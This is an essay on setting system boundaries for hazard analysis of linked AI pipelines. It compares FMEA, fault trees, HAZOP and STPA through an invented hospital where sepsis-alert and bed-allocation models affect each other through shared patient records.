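# Bounding the scope of safety analysis for interconnected AI pipelines

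## AI pipelines, system boundaries and causes

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that works out how a system could harm people and what could cause that harm, ideally before an accident. Engineers have practised it since the 1940s, first on military equipment and later on spacecraft, nuclear plants and airliners (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, *From Silos to Systems*, 2024). It is the first of eight steps in the safety assessment in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Later steps, such as designing and testing safeguards, build on its findings, so a cause that it misses has few other chances to be found.

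Every safety analysis has a limit, called the system boundary. Analysts examine what lies inside the boundary and treat everything else as surroundings. The boundary is fairly easy to draw for a water pump but much harder to draw for AI systems that share data, because people act on one system's output and their actions change the data that the others receive.

### Why a review needs a boundary

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg et al., 1981), a manual for the US nuclear regulator, uses a desk telephone to show how to choose a system's boundary. The system could be the telephone alone, or it could extend to the line to the wall, the pole outside, or the whole national network. The choice depends on the fault being analysed. If the bell is too quiet to hear from the far end of the house, the boundary can be drawn close around the telephone. If there is static on the line, the boundary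 has to be much further out. This outer boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is. Analysts also set a limit of resolution, the smallest unit they take apart, which determines the level of detail.

A safety analysis with too narrow a boundary misses causes of harm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical case. A model predicts that patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance is 10% or better. The transplant patients don't get ECMO and die, so the records match the model's prediction. After retraining, the predicted chance falls to 0%. A review that covered only the model and compared its predictions with recorded outcomes would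 find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the treatment rule, which is outside that boundary. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) formally describes models like this, whose use harms a group of patients while their measured ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients stays good.

If the boundary is too wide, the analysis never gets finished. According to the National Academies, safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system. No review could meet that standard if it were taken literally. Vesely and colleagues accept that deadlines force decisions before the information is complete, and they warn that an expert who follows each interesting question to the next can end up far from anything the decision needs. For example, the state of the upper atmosphere affects television reception, but the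 owner of the set does better to ask which way the roof antenna should point. When money, time or staff run short, Vesely and colleagues advise moving the boundary in and expecting less from the analysis. A review that shrinks its boundary must therefore also limit its conclusion to what the smaller analysis supports.

Chains of causes also have no natural end. Rasmussen observed in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the causes of an accident depends on a pragmatic stop-rule, a practical decision about when to stop looking for earlier causes. For example, a blocked filter might be traced to a missed inspection, which might be traced to a budget cut, and all three are causes of the accident.

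One common stop-rule sets the boundary by control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, find it most useful to include the parts that the designers have some control over. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put up fences there but not on the neighbour's house. This rule can conflict with the one from the telephone example. If the static comes from equipment that the telephone's designers cannot control, the boundary excludes the cause of the caller's complaint.

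### Losses, hazards and causes

Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear power plant to distinguish losses, hazards and surrounding conditions. The deaths of people living nearby would be a loss. The hazard is the release of radioactive material, which engineers can do something about. Wind blowing towards a town is a surrounding condition, which they cannot control.

| Term | Meaning | Example at a nuclear plant |
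|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that stakeholders will not accept | Radiation kills people living nearby |
| Hazard | A system state that leads to a loss under unfavourable surrounding conditions | The plant releases radioactive material |
| Cause | Something that helps to bring the hazard about | A coolant pipe cracks |
| Part | A unit into which a method divides the system for analysis | The cooling system |
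| Interface | A point at which data, commands or physical effects pass between parts | The cable that brings electricity to the cooling pumps |
| Outside cause | A cause of a hazard that arises beyond the part under review | A storm brings down the grid line that feeds the cable |
| Common cause | One fault that disables several parts at once | A flood drowns the main and the backup generator |

Whether a cause counts as external depends on which part is under review. The storm is external to a review of the cooling system but falls within the scope of a review of the grid. Analysts of the cooling system usually assume that the pumps will have power when needed. This is an interface assumption, a condition that one part relies on another to maintain, and it is reliable only to the extent that someone has checked it.

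Leveson and Thomas warn against including causes in the list of hazards. "Brake failure" is a possible cause, and a list that starts from such failures makes less obvious causes easy to overlook. This warning is important for AI, where problems often arise without anything breaking. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, point out that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse.

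### The steps of an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is the chain of steps from data collection through training to a model's output and its use. People and instruments record data. Software cleans the records, joins them and converts them into input variables, called features. A training program then fits a model to past examples, each pairing inputs with a known outcome, called the label. After testing the model, the developers connect it to live records, and it returns a prediction or score that a person or another program acts on. The developers may retrain the model on newer records some months later.

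The model is a small part of the system. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) estimate that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. Naveed and colleagues likewise include the data sources, the servers, the application that uses the predictions and the people who run the system. They reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources on how organisations monitor such systems after launch. Most of the monitoring focuses on the step from prepared input to model output, and no source covers the whole system. Monitoring differs from hazard analysis, and companies may do more than they publish, but the review is still a fair indication of where people draw the system boundary when the choice is theirs.

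That line leaves out much of what determines a model's behaviour. A reviewer of ordinary software can compare a program's code with a written specification. According to the National Academies, the data are the specification for a machine-learning component, and they are always an incomplete one. The data come from elsewhere, so errors can have outside causes. In an example from *Machine Learning in Health Care* (2019), a hospital laboratory installs a new blood analyser, the labels and formats of its results change, and errors appear further down in the data processing. The team that runs the model may never hear about the new analyser.

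Because models are retrained, the analysis also needs a boundary in time. Vesely and colleagues hold that changing a part changes the system, and that a redesigned system needs its own analysis. They had design modifications and failed aircraft engines in mind. A retrained model is also a changed part, and a new one may arrive every few months, so reviewers have to decide whether their analysis covers one version of the model or the process that produces new versions.

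### Four ways pipelines become linked

Sculley and colleagues wrote about technical debt, the maintenance work that builds up when engineers take shortcuts. Their paper draws on experience with live systems and gives no figures for how often each problem occurs. It has lasted because it describes concretely how machine learning erodes the boundaries that software engineers rely on.

Shared data is the most obvious link between models. *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)* (2020) describes a health system that built three models, for death in hospital, death within 180 days and readmission within 30 days, and integrated them into one electronic record. An error in a shared record store can reach every model that reads it, so the store is a likely source of common-cause failures. Sculley and colleagues note that these dependencies are hard to trace. Compilers can list which pieces of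 code depend on which, but comparable tools for data are far less common. In their example, a company switches to new product numbers but temporarily keeps the old ones in its database, and a model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in. The damage can spread beyond that one input, because a change in one feature's values can alter the weight that a retrained model gives to all the others. They call this CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

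Pipelines also become linked when one model's output is another's input. Suppose an upstream model overstates every risk by ten percentage points, and a downstream model, fitted to those scores, subtracts ten to compensate. If the upstream team corrects the error, the downstream scores will be ten points too low, even though nobody changed the downstream model. Sculley and colleagues describe stacks of such models, each correcting the one below, in which improving any single model makes the whole system worse. Engineers can protect a downstream model by giving it a frozen copy of the upstream signal, but the copy goes stale and someone has to maintain several versions.

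A model can also have undeclared consumers, which are systems that use its output without its owners' knowledge. For example, an engineer working against a deadline may find predictions from another team's model in a log or shared file and build on them. The model's next update may then break a system that appears on none of its owners' diagrams. Undeclared consumers make it hard to draw a boundary, because an analyst cannot make a reasoned decision to exclude a system they don't know about. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, which at least force other teams to ask before using the predictions.

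Feedback loops, in which a pipeline's output alters its own later input or training data, are the hardest of the four to see. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a lender that uses a model to approve loans and then has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct loop, and they worry more about hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system picks the products on a web page while another picks the reviews beside them. A change to either alters what visitors click on, which alters the behaviour of the other. Two investment firms with separate stock-prediction models can influence each other in the same way without exchanging any files. Inspecting the software would not reveal that link, because it runs through the market. *FairSense* (2025), a framework for studying fairness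 over time, treats feedback loops as system-level phenomena that call for a model of the system, its environment and the interactions between them. Meeting that requirement means including much of what a boundary would normally exclude from the analysis.

### Two hospital pipelines

The running example is an invented hospital with two AI pipelines. A different team runs each pipeline, and both pipelines read from the same patient record store.

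The sepsis-alert pipeline looks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reads vital signs, test results and treatments from the store and gives each patient a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, the pipeline alerts a nurse and a doctor, who may order more blood tests and start fluids and antibiotics. The bed-allocation pipeline uses the same store to estimate how likely each patient is to deteriorate, and recommends either a general ward or a closely monitored unit. Nurses take vital signs every four hours on the general ward, while equipment records them every few minutes in the monitored unit.

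Alerts change treatment and tests, and bed placement changes how often staff measure the patient. Staff and equipment record the results in the data store, and each team periodically retrains its model on the store's data, although no declared link passes either model's score to the other.

The most important loss here is a patient's death or lasting organ damage from sepsis that staff treated too late. The hazard is that a patient with developing sepsis goes untreated. A frail patient or a fast-moving infection would be the unfavourable surrounding condition.

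Now suppose the alerts work. A patient arrives with a fever and a racing pulse, the alert goes out, antibiotics follow, and sepsis never develops. The store then holds warning signs with no sepsis after them. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this a label inversion, meaning that a deployed model has changed the recorded outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same effect in a model that predicts septic shock, which appears to overestimate risk because doctors acted on its warnings. After retraining, the hospital's sepsis model may give lower scores to patients with the same signs.

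The bed-allocation model also learns from those records. Patients with a fever and a racing pulse seem to do fine in them, so the model may start to recommend the general ward for such patients. The sepsis model receives a reading every four hours there, so its alert for the next such patient may come late. Vaid and colleagues point to a similar interaction between real clinical outcomes. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it, so a kidney injury model changes the records later used to build a mortality model.

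The effect could also run the other way. Extra blood tests after an alert might raise the bed-allocation model's estimate of risk and send more patients to monitored beds than need them. Nobody could tell which effect would be larger without studying both pipelines and the staff between them. Each team could review its own pipeline and truthfully report that its software worked as designed. The sepsis team might list "sparse vital signs" as a data problem without knowing why it was growing. A review of both pipelines would expose the link, but it would also raise the question of whether to include the laboratory, nurse staffing and the clinics that refer patients, since they all affect the store too.

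Engineers have several established methods for deciding such things, among them failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Any of them, applied to this hospital, has to answer three questions:

1. Where do the parts divide? The record store could be a part in its own right, or belong to both pipelines, or count as surroundings.
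2. Which causes belong to each part? Four-hourly readings on the general ward could be a fault of the sepsis pipeline's input, a consequence of bed allocation, or ordinary nursing practice that neither team examines.
3. What happens to outside causes? When the sepsis team traces late alerts to bed placement, it could analyse that cause itself, turn it into a condition that the bed-allocation team must keep, or write it down and stop.

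## Dividing a system by component, fault event and process section

FMEA, fault tree analysis and HAZOP divide a system differently because they have different starting points. In FMEA, analysts pick a component, suppose it has failed and work out the effects. In fault tree analysis, they pick an unwanted event and work back to its possible causes. In HAZOP, a team picks a section of the process and considers how it could depart from what its designers intended. The starting point affects which causes analysts find.

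### Components in FMEA

Vesely and colleagues explain FMEA with two amplifiers connected side by side, so that either can carry the signal alone. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The crudest estimate assumes that any failure brings down the system, so the analyst adds the two chances and gets 2 in 1,000. FMEA refines this by separating failure modes, the different ways in which a component can fail. An amplifier that fails "open" passes no signal but leaves the other one working, while an amplifier that short-circuits brings down the system. In the example, 90% of failures are open, 5% are short circuits and 5% belong to 28 other modes, which the analysts treat as critical as a precaution. Only a tenth of each amplifier's failures are then counted as critical, and the estimate drops to 2 in 10,000.

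What counts as a component depends on the level of detail. In another of their examples, corrosion jams an actuator, the device that moves a valve, so the valve can't open and no fuel reaches the engine. "Valve unable to open" is an effect for the engineer analysing the actuator, a failure mode for the engineer analysing the valve, and the mechanism behind "no flow" for the engineer responsible for the fuel subsystem. The analyses connect because an effect in one team's worksheet becomes a failure mode in the worksheet of the team above. The teams need to describe the fault in the same terms, or the entries won't match.

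FMEA assigns each cause to the component that it makes fail. The worksheet for the amplifiers has columns for the component, its chance of failure, its failure modes, the share of failures due to each mode, and the effect on the system. It has no column for a cause in another component. Vesely and colleagues describe a variant, Fault Hazard Analysis, that adds one. Engineers developed it for projects in which many organisations build the parts and one has to integrate them, and first used it successfully on the Minuteman III missile programme. They trace each effect as far as a relevant interface. They also record which upstream component could have set off the fault, and which operating or environmental conditions the component is sensitive to. In the invented hospital, the upstream column would prompt the sepsis team to write "bed allocation" next to "sparse vital signs". The column takes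 little work to add, but it only helps if somebody on the team knows what is upstream.

FMEA is weakest where one cause disables several components. The "open" mode counts as harmless because the other amplifier still works. But if both amplifiers draw power from the same supply and it fails, both stop working, and neither row of the worksheet shows this. Vesely and colleagues point out that the crude estimate covers common causes, since it already treats every single failure as a failure of the system. The more realistic figure of 2 in 10,000 doesn't cover them.

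FMEA also does not naturally cover problems in which no component has failed. One of the handbook's authors had worked as a draughtsman on minesweepers, where separate groups drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing. When the groups combined their drawings of one compartment, they found that a drain from the deck above would keep the door from opening properly, although neither the door nor the drain was defective.

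Manufacturers use a version called process FMEA, in which the unit is a production step, such as drilling or painting, and the failure modes are the ways that step can go wrong. By convention, the team assumes that incoming parts and materials are correct unless past deliveries have given it reason to doubt them. This keeps the work manageable, because otherwise every workshop would have to analyse its suppliers and its suppliers' suppliers. But it also means that a single interface assumption covers all incoming parts and materials.

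The US Department of Energy (2004), in a handbook on chemical process hazards, gives two worked examples of what such an assumption can hide. In the first, maintenance staff test each delivery of chlorine because the supplier once sent a cylinder of phosgene, a highly poisonous gas. In the second, the supplier of hydrogen fluoride had never caused a problem, so nobody had considered testing the deliveries. The analysts recommend investigating what would happen if something else arrived. Both examples come from a checklist analysis, and the checklist includes a question about whether staff check each delivery. A process FMEA team that follows the convention would have no occasion to ask that question.

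The convention hides more when the incoming material is data. Staff can test a cylinder before connecting it, but a late or wrongly coded blood result is still a plausible number in the right format. Data also come from people who don't think of themselves as suppliers. A ward nurse who starts recording temperatures differently has no contract with the sepsis team and no reason to warn it. Unlike a delivery of steel, the hospital's records also depend partly on the sepsis model's past alerts, so a team that assumes the records are correct also assumes that those alerts have not distorted them.

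### Fault events in a fault tree

Engineers originally drew fault trees to show how the failures listed in FMEAs combine to cause a particular event, according to the Department of Energy's handbook. The analyst writes this top event at the head of a page, with its causes underneath, connected by gates. Under an AND gate, all the causes have to occur together. For example, a site loses its direct-current power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. Under an OR gate, one cause is enough. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until the tree reaches the limit of resolution. Vesely and colleagues stress that a fault tree covers only faults that contribute to the top event, and only the ones that the analyst finds most credible.

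The unit of division is the fault, a statement of what is wrong and when. A fault need not involve a failure. Vesely and colleagues give the example of General Beauregard, who sent an order and then two amended versions by separate messengers during an early battle of the American Civil War. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong order, which harmed the progress of the battle. Data pipelines can easily produce the same fault. A delayed blood result may arrive after a newer one and overwrite it, even though every program worked as intended.

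The handbook sorts component faults into three kinds:

- A primary fault occurs under conditions that the component was designed for. A tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld.
- A secondary fault occurs under conditions that it was not designed for. A tank bursts above its rated pressure.
- In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. An arming device in a warhead closes too soon because of a false signal from upstream.

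In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a later manual for NASA, command faults also include cases where a component does not operate because it has lost its signal or control power.

Suppose the sepsis model gives a dangerously low score. If a programming error caused it, the fault is primary. If the hospital used a model developed for adults on a newborn, the fault is secondary. If the model calculated correctly from out-of-date blood results, the fault is a command fault. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts often leave out secondary failures because they tacitly assume the design conditions will hold. Leaving them out would be serious for a machine-learning model, because its design conditions are largely the data it learned from, and the patient population changes over time.

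The three categories also determine where a cause goes. Primary and secondary faults stay with the component. A command fault takes the analyst to the next component upstream, where the same three possibilities come up again. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with a signal that passes from A to both B and C, then to D, and finally to E. D needs a signal from only one of B and C. The top event is "no signal to E", and the analyst works back as follows:

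1. E gets no signal because D has no output.
2. Either D received an input and failed to pass it on, or D received no input.
3. If D received no input, both B and C were silent.
4. Each of them either failed or received no input from A.
5. A either failed or received no input itself.

The search for causes stops at "no input to A" because whatever feeds A is outside the boundary, so this becomes one of the basic events at the bottom of the fault tree. A failure inside D is also a basic event, but only because the analyst chose not to break D down further. The causes of "no input to A" might fill another tree as large as this one.

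The analyst has to take one step at a time, because jumping from "no signal to E" straight to "no input to D" misses the possibility that D itself failed. Stamatelatos and colleagues make the same point with the example of a tap that has no water. The immediate causes are a blocked tap or no water reaching it, and the analyst checks the pipe and the next valve before considering whether the water company has turned off the supply. The procedure is slow, but it reliably finds outside causes as long as the boundary allows the search to continue.

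A badly placed boundary can hide a common cause. In the tree above, the branches through B and C both lead back to A, which shows that one fault at A stops everything. If the analysts had left A outside the boundary, the tree would end in two events, "no input to B" and "no input to C", without showing that they share a source. Someone who assigned each event a probability of 1 in 1,000 and assumed they were independent would calculate the probability of both as one in a million. Vesely and colleagues warn about results like this. In their example, duplicate equipment reduces the probability of failure inside the boundary to one in a million, but the events left outside have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the system looks about a hundred times safer than it is.

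Fault tree analysts have several ways to mark a cause they don't pursue. A diamond stands for an undeveloped event, a fault the analyst has not broken down. A triangle marks a transfer, where the tree continues on another sheet that another team can supply. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend always showing the interfaces on the tree, with the state the analyst assumes for each, so that other people can see where the analysis ends and attach their own trees later. In their account, analysts typically include power and water supplies and must define the assumed condition of any they exclude.

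This leaves a visible record of outside causes, which the basic FMEA worksheet does not. But according to both handbooks, the diamond can mean either that the event matters too little to pursue or that the analyst lacks the information to pursue it. A reader who sees "laboratory results late" in a diamond cannot tell which meaning applies.

Transfers work best when the parts exchange something simple. Vesely and colleagues observe that interface problems often lie in control systems and advise against splitting a control system between analyses. They would instead mark a place in the fault tree for a single analysis of the whole control system. STPA divides the system by control relationships from the start.

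Ignoring the links between components makes sense for hardware but needs care in an AI pipeline. Vesely and colleagues ignore the links in their example of parts A to E, and they point out that this assumes the wires, pipes or lines of command cannot fail. In their experience, passive components such as wires are commonly a hundred to a thousand times more reliable than active ones such as pumps. There is no reason to expect the same of data links, which convert, join and relabel the records they carry.

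The other simplification is that a fault tree shows one configuration at one moment and cannot contain a loop. An analyst who traces a missed sepsis alert back through bed placement and the bed-allocation model's training records ends up at the sepsis model's earlier alerts. Analysts have to cut such a loop somewhere to finish the tree, and Stamatelatos and colleagues list guidance on how to do so among the additions to the older handbook. Readers need to know where the cut is, because the tree does not show what happens the second time round the loop.

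### Process sections in HAZOP

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, traces it to the British company ICI, where engineers began developing it in 1964 while designing a phenol plant and tried out the full method in 1968. They meant it for large plants that run continuously in a steady state. A team of engineers and operators goes through a drawing of the plant section by section, and each section is called a node.

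A node is usually a length of pipe or a vessel, but it can also be a step in a procedure or a control loop, according to Primatech, a process-safety consultancy. The Petro Solutions, a process-safety consultant's website, recommends ending a node where the purpose of the equipment changes, where the material changes phase or composition, or at a major piece of equipment. As a rule of thumb, it suggests no more than five valves or pumps per node. Very small nodes make the team repeat itself. Very large nodes hide problems because, as Primatech explains, "high temperature" means several things at once if parts of the node run at different temperatures, and the team loses track. "Late data" would be just as confusing in a node that covered the hospital's whole record store, since it could refer to vital signs, blood results or discharge codes.

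The Petro Solutions also treats each operating mode of a node as a separate node, because different modes, such as normal running and regeneration, involve different hazards. By the same reasoning, a model that scores patients every hour and learns from their records every few months would need two nodes.

For each node, the team first states the design intent, meaning what the designers want to happen there. It then combines guide words with the relevant quantities. "No" and "flow" give "no flow", while "as well as" and "composition" give "contamination". Each combination is a deviation, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Primatech reports that many teams skip the design intent and pick quantities from a checklist, which probably makes them miss scenarios. This could easily happen with data, because a list of the columns in a database does not include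 how fresh each value has to be.

The usual practice is to look for causes only inside the node being studied and to follow their consequences wherever they lead. Suppose a pipeline has ten nodes in a row, each with one place where dirt can get in, and dirt travels downstream. Dirt found in the tenth node could have come from any of the ten. A team that listed every possible source at every node would write one entry for the first node, two for the second and so on, 55 in total. If the team lists only the source inside each node and follows the dirt downstream, it writes ten entries and still covers every case. Anyone who later adds up how often contamination occurs will also count each source only once.

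The saving depends on every cause lying inside a node that somebody examines. Dirt may arrive at the first node from a unit outside the study, and a team that follows the rule strictly then has nowhere to record it. Crawley therefore advises agreeing on the study's start and end points beforehand, and notes that they may lie in another process. ABS Group's *Node Analysis Issue*, a page from a guide to classifying the causes of accidents, describes a waste tank that exploded after incompatible materials mixed in it. In an earlier hazard review, the reviewers had not considered every source of material that could enter the tank. The same oversight is possible with a patient record store, whose sources are harder to see than pipes.

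Shared utilities cause a different problem, because a power cut starts outside the nodes but affects all of them. A team studying one node might note that a backup pump takes over when the main pump stops, but miss that both use the same power supply. Such oversights are more likely when the work is split between several studies. *Beyond HAZOP*, a chemical-engineering paper on common causes, describes how companies divide large production units between studies for reasons unrelated to the process, such as who manages each unit or how long a study would take. Analysing the pieces separately can miss common causes, including the loss of a service across the whole site.

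Crawley describes an accident in which the shared part was only a vent pipe. Two tanks of salt water stood on an offshore platform, one about 20 metres above the other, and shared a vent that also let air in to prevent a vacuum. The flow into the upper tank had roughly doubled over five years, and the staff had come to rely on its overflow pipe to control the water level. During an upset, water got into the vent line, which sloped to a low point where water could collect and briefly block it. Air could not get in, and one of the tanks collapsed.

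The investigators struggled to explain the collapse until they ran a HAZOP across the linked drawings, including both tanks and the vent. One guide word then led a team member to the answer. Crawley concludes that a HAZOP would probably not have identified the problem beforehand. This is one engineer's judgement about one accident, but the case suggests that the guide words were adequate, since they worked once the team considered both tanks and the vent together and knew what it was trying to explain.

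The guides offer different remedies. Primatech recommends adding global nodes, which represent the whole process, for events such as floods and power cuts and for scenarios with causes in more than one node. The Petro Solutions puts a global node at the end of the study and also gives shared networks, such as cooling water, their own nodes. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) have the team finish all the lines in a section of the plant and then review the whole drawing with extra guide words. This review helps with anything that fits on one drawing, but a cooling-water network may span dozens of drawings.

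The guidance also differs on how strictly to apply a node's boundary. The New South Wales Department of Planning confines discussion of each guide word to the marked pipe, the vessels at each end and the equipment in between. Petro Solutions allows teams to apply deviations beyond the node. It adds that they should not ignore operations outside the formal scope and should send recommendations to outside parties where necessary. The looser rule brings back some of the double counting, but counting a cause twice does less harm than missing it. It looks like the better choice for linked AI pipelines, where much of the trouble comes from upstream.

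None of these guides reports a test of its rule. Primatech says that a process can be divided into nodes in more than one way, and that different divisions should give equivalent results, although nobody has proven this empirically. Half a century of use gives the claim some support for chemical plants. AI pipelines have no such history, and teams that adapt HAZOP to machine learning have to decide for themselves what a node is.

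### Laboratory results six hours late

One fault in the invented hospital shows how the three methods differ. At 08:00 a nurse takes blood from a patient who is developing sepsis. The result should reach the record store at 09:00 but does not arrive until 15:00. Meanwhile, the sepsis model uses yesterday's normal result, so its score stays below the threshold and nobody receives an alert. The bed-allocation model also uses yesterday's result and recommends the general ward.

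Whether the FMEA has an entry for the late laboratory result depends on its list of components. If the list includes the link between the laboratory and the store, "delivers results late" is one of that link's failure modes. One level up, the store holds old values, and above that the sepsis score is too low and the alert is late. If the list begins with the store and the team assumes that incoming data are correct, the FMEA has no entry for late results. The row for the sepsis model would not help, because the model worked. The team might even decide that a late alert is tolerable because equipment in the monitored unit would pick up the patient's decline, but the late result also makes it less likely that the patient is in that unit.

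A fault tree analyst would start with "no alert by 10:00 for a patient developing sepsis". Either the alert program received a high score and did nothing, or it never received one. If the program never received a high score, either the model miscalculated or it used old values. If the model used old values, either the store lost the new result or the result had not arrived. The analyst would reach "laboratory results late" in a few steps, even if the search then had to stop at the boundary.

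In a HAZOP, the node could be the delivery of test results from the laboratory bench to the store, and the design intent could be that each result arrives within an hour. Primatech's list of guide words has none for timing, but teams that study sequences or software commonly add "early" and "late". The deviation "late results" could come from a broken analyser, a stalled message queue, or a link that rejects a new test code. The team would then trace the consequences into both pipelines. If the team starts with the store as the node, the causes of the deviation lie outside it, and the team's next step depends on which guide it follows.

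| Method | Entry if the review includes the laboratory | Entry if the review begins at the record store |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The link delivers results late, so the store holds old values and the alert is late | None, if the team assumes that incoming data are correct |
| Fault tree analysis | "Results late", with its possible causes underneath | "Results late", as an undeveloped event or a transfer |
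| HAZOP | "Late results", with causes in the laboratory or link and consequences for both pipelines | "Late results" with no cause in the node, which the team either drops or refers to the laboratory |

Moving the boundary by one step removes the FMEA entry but leaves a marker in the fault tree. However, the fault tree contains only what leads to a missed alert, so the patient's placement on the general ward would need its own tree. A HAZOP team that followed the consequences forward would come across that placement. For this reason, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend working both backwards, which keeps the analysis focused on the unwanted event, and forwards, which helps make it broad enough.

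Suppose, however, that nothing in the laboratory has broken. The sepsis alerts have led doctors to order more blood tests, the extra samples form a queue, and the results come late. An FMEA team would find no failed component. A fault tree analyst with a wide enough boundary would trace the late results to the queue, the queue to the extra tests, and the tests to the alerts. This would lead back to the sepsis model, creating a loop that the analyst would have to cut. A HAZOP team could find the problem by considering "more alerts" at the node where alerts go out and following the consequences as far as the laboratory, but it would need someone who knew how many samples the laboratory could process in a day.

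## Dividing a system by who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled, whereas FMEA, fault tree analysis and HAZOP start from something going wrong. Leveson and Thomas treat an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

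Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can analyse components separately and combine the results only if, among other conditions, the components behave the same alone as together and no feedback loops affect them. The two hospital pipelines fail the second condition because each changes the records that both learn from.

### Hazards inside the boundary, conditions outside it

In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts define the purpose of the analysis. They list the losses that stakeholders want to prevent, set the system boundary, and then list the system's hazards. The boundary includes whatever the designers have some control over, because they can eliminate hazards or reduce their effects only by changing things they control.

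For the same reason, a hazard has to be a state of the system inside the boundary. In STPA, an aircraft being damaged by bad weather is a hazard, but the weather itself is not, because designers can't control it. They can help pilots avoid storms or build the aircraft to withstand them.

The definition of a hazard covers conditions outside the boundary with the phrase "unfavourable surrounding conditions", which Leveson and Thomas take to mean the worst case. At the nuclear plant, analysts assume the wind blows towards the town, even if it rarely does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 paper that applies STPA to frontier AI systems, uses the same definition.

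Assuming the worst case saves work because nobody has to forecast the wind. In the hospital, the sepsis team can assume a frail patient and a fast infection without estimating how common they are. However, analysts can only assume the worst case they can imagine, and a team that has never heard of the bed-allocation pipeline will not consider what it might do.

Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint. "A patient with developing sepsis goes untreated" becomes "staff must treat every patient with developing sepsis in time". The sepsis software cannot meet this constraint alone, because it does not treat patients. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide to using STPA on software, states that software alone does not typically lead to losses. Analysts often have to look at the larger system that uses the software, which here includes the ward staff.

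### How much control is enough

Control is a matter of degree, and the phrase "some control" does not specify how much is required. The sepsis team, for example, writes the alerts and can train nurses to respond to them, but it can't order a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. One analyst might include the ward staff while another stops at the alert, and both could claim to follow the rule.

Published guidance and practice show this range. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, a 2025 study of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, equates the boundary with the "range of ownership and analysis". The designer cannot access components outside it to upgrade them. This is narrower than "some control", since people can often influence equipment they do not own. The Eclipse glossary calls the boundary an "arbitrary construct" that may mark only a division of responsibility. Paz (2025),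 in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, describes control over deployed AI as "partial, provisional, and often illusory". His working paper argues this from complex systems theory without testing it, but the hospital example alone shows that the boundary is open to dispute.

Analysts can make the judgement more precise by using four conditions for control that Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, takes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. The sepsis team has a goal for bed placement, because it wants frequent readings, and it can look up each patient's ward in the record store. But it can't move patients and doesn't know how the other pipeline chooses beds, so bed placement is outside the boundary by this test. The nurses' response to alerts is a better candidate for inclusion,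 because the team can measure it and change it through training and alert design.

Analysts still have to use judgement, but the four conditions make that judgement easier to record. A note such as "bed placement excluded: visible to us, but not ours to change" gives the bed-allocation team something to check and a later reviewer a reason to reopen the question if the hospital reorganises. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to document their assumptions, including any losses they leave out.

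A disputed boundary also matters less in STPA than in a fault tree, where the search for causes stops at the boundary. In STPA, the boundary limits which hazards the analysts try to prevent, but they can still trace those hazards to causes outside it.

### Control structures

In the second step, analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of controllers and what they control. Each controller sends control actions, such as commands, down to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. It also has a process model, which is its information about the process, and a control algorithm, the rule that turns this information into actions. In a human controller, the process model is a mental model and the control algorithm is the person's way of making decisions. *RL-STPA*, a 2026 adaptation of the method, points out that STPA's steps map most clearly onto engineered components, so they need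 reinterpreting when the controller is a trained neural network.

A controller's vertical position shows its authority. Air traffic controllers instruct pilots, so they appear above pilots. A pilot's emergency declaration also prompts a response from air traffic control, but Leveson and Thomas count the declaration as feedback. Control requires a decision made to achieve a goal, and it usually comes with authority and supervision.

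By this standard, a sepsis alert could be either a command or feedback. If the hospital requires staff to examine a patient within 30 minutes of an alert, the alert works as a command, much like the collision warnings that pilots have to follow. If staff may ignore it, it is closer to feedback. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom rarely matter much, because a later step also looks for missing and delayed feedback.

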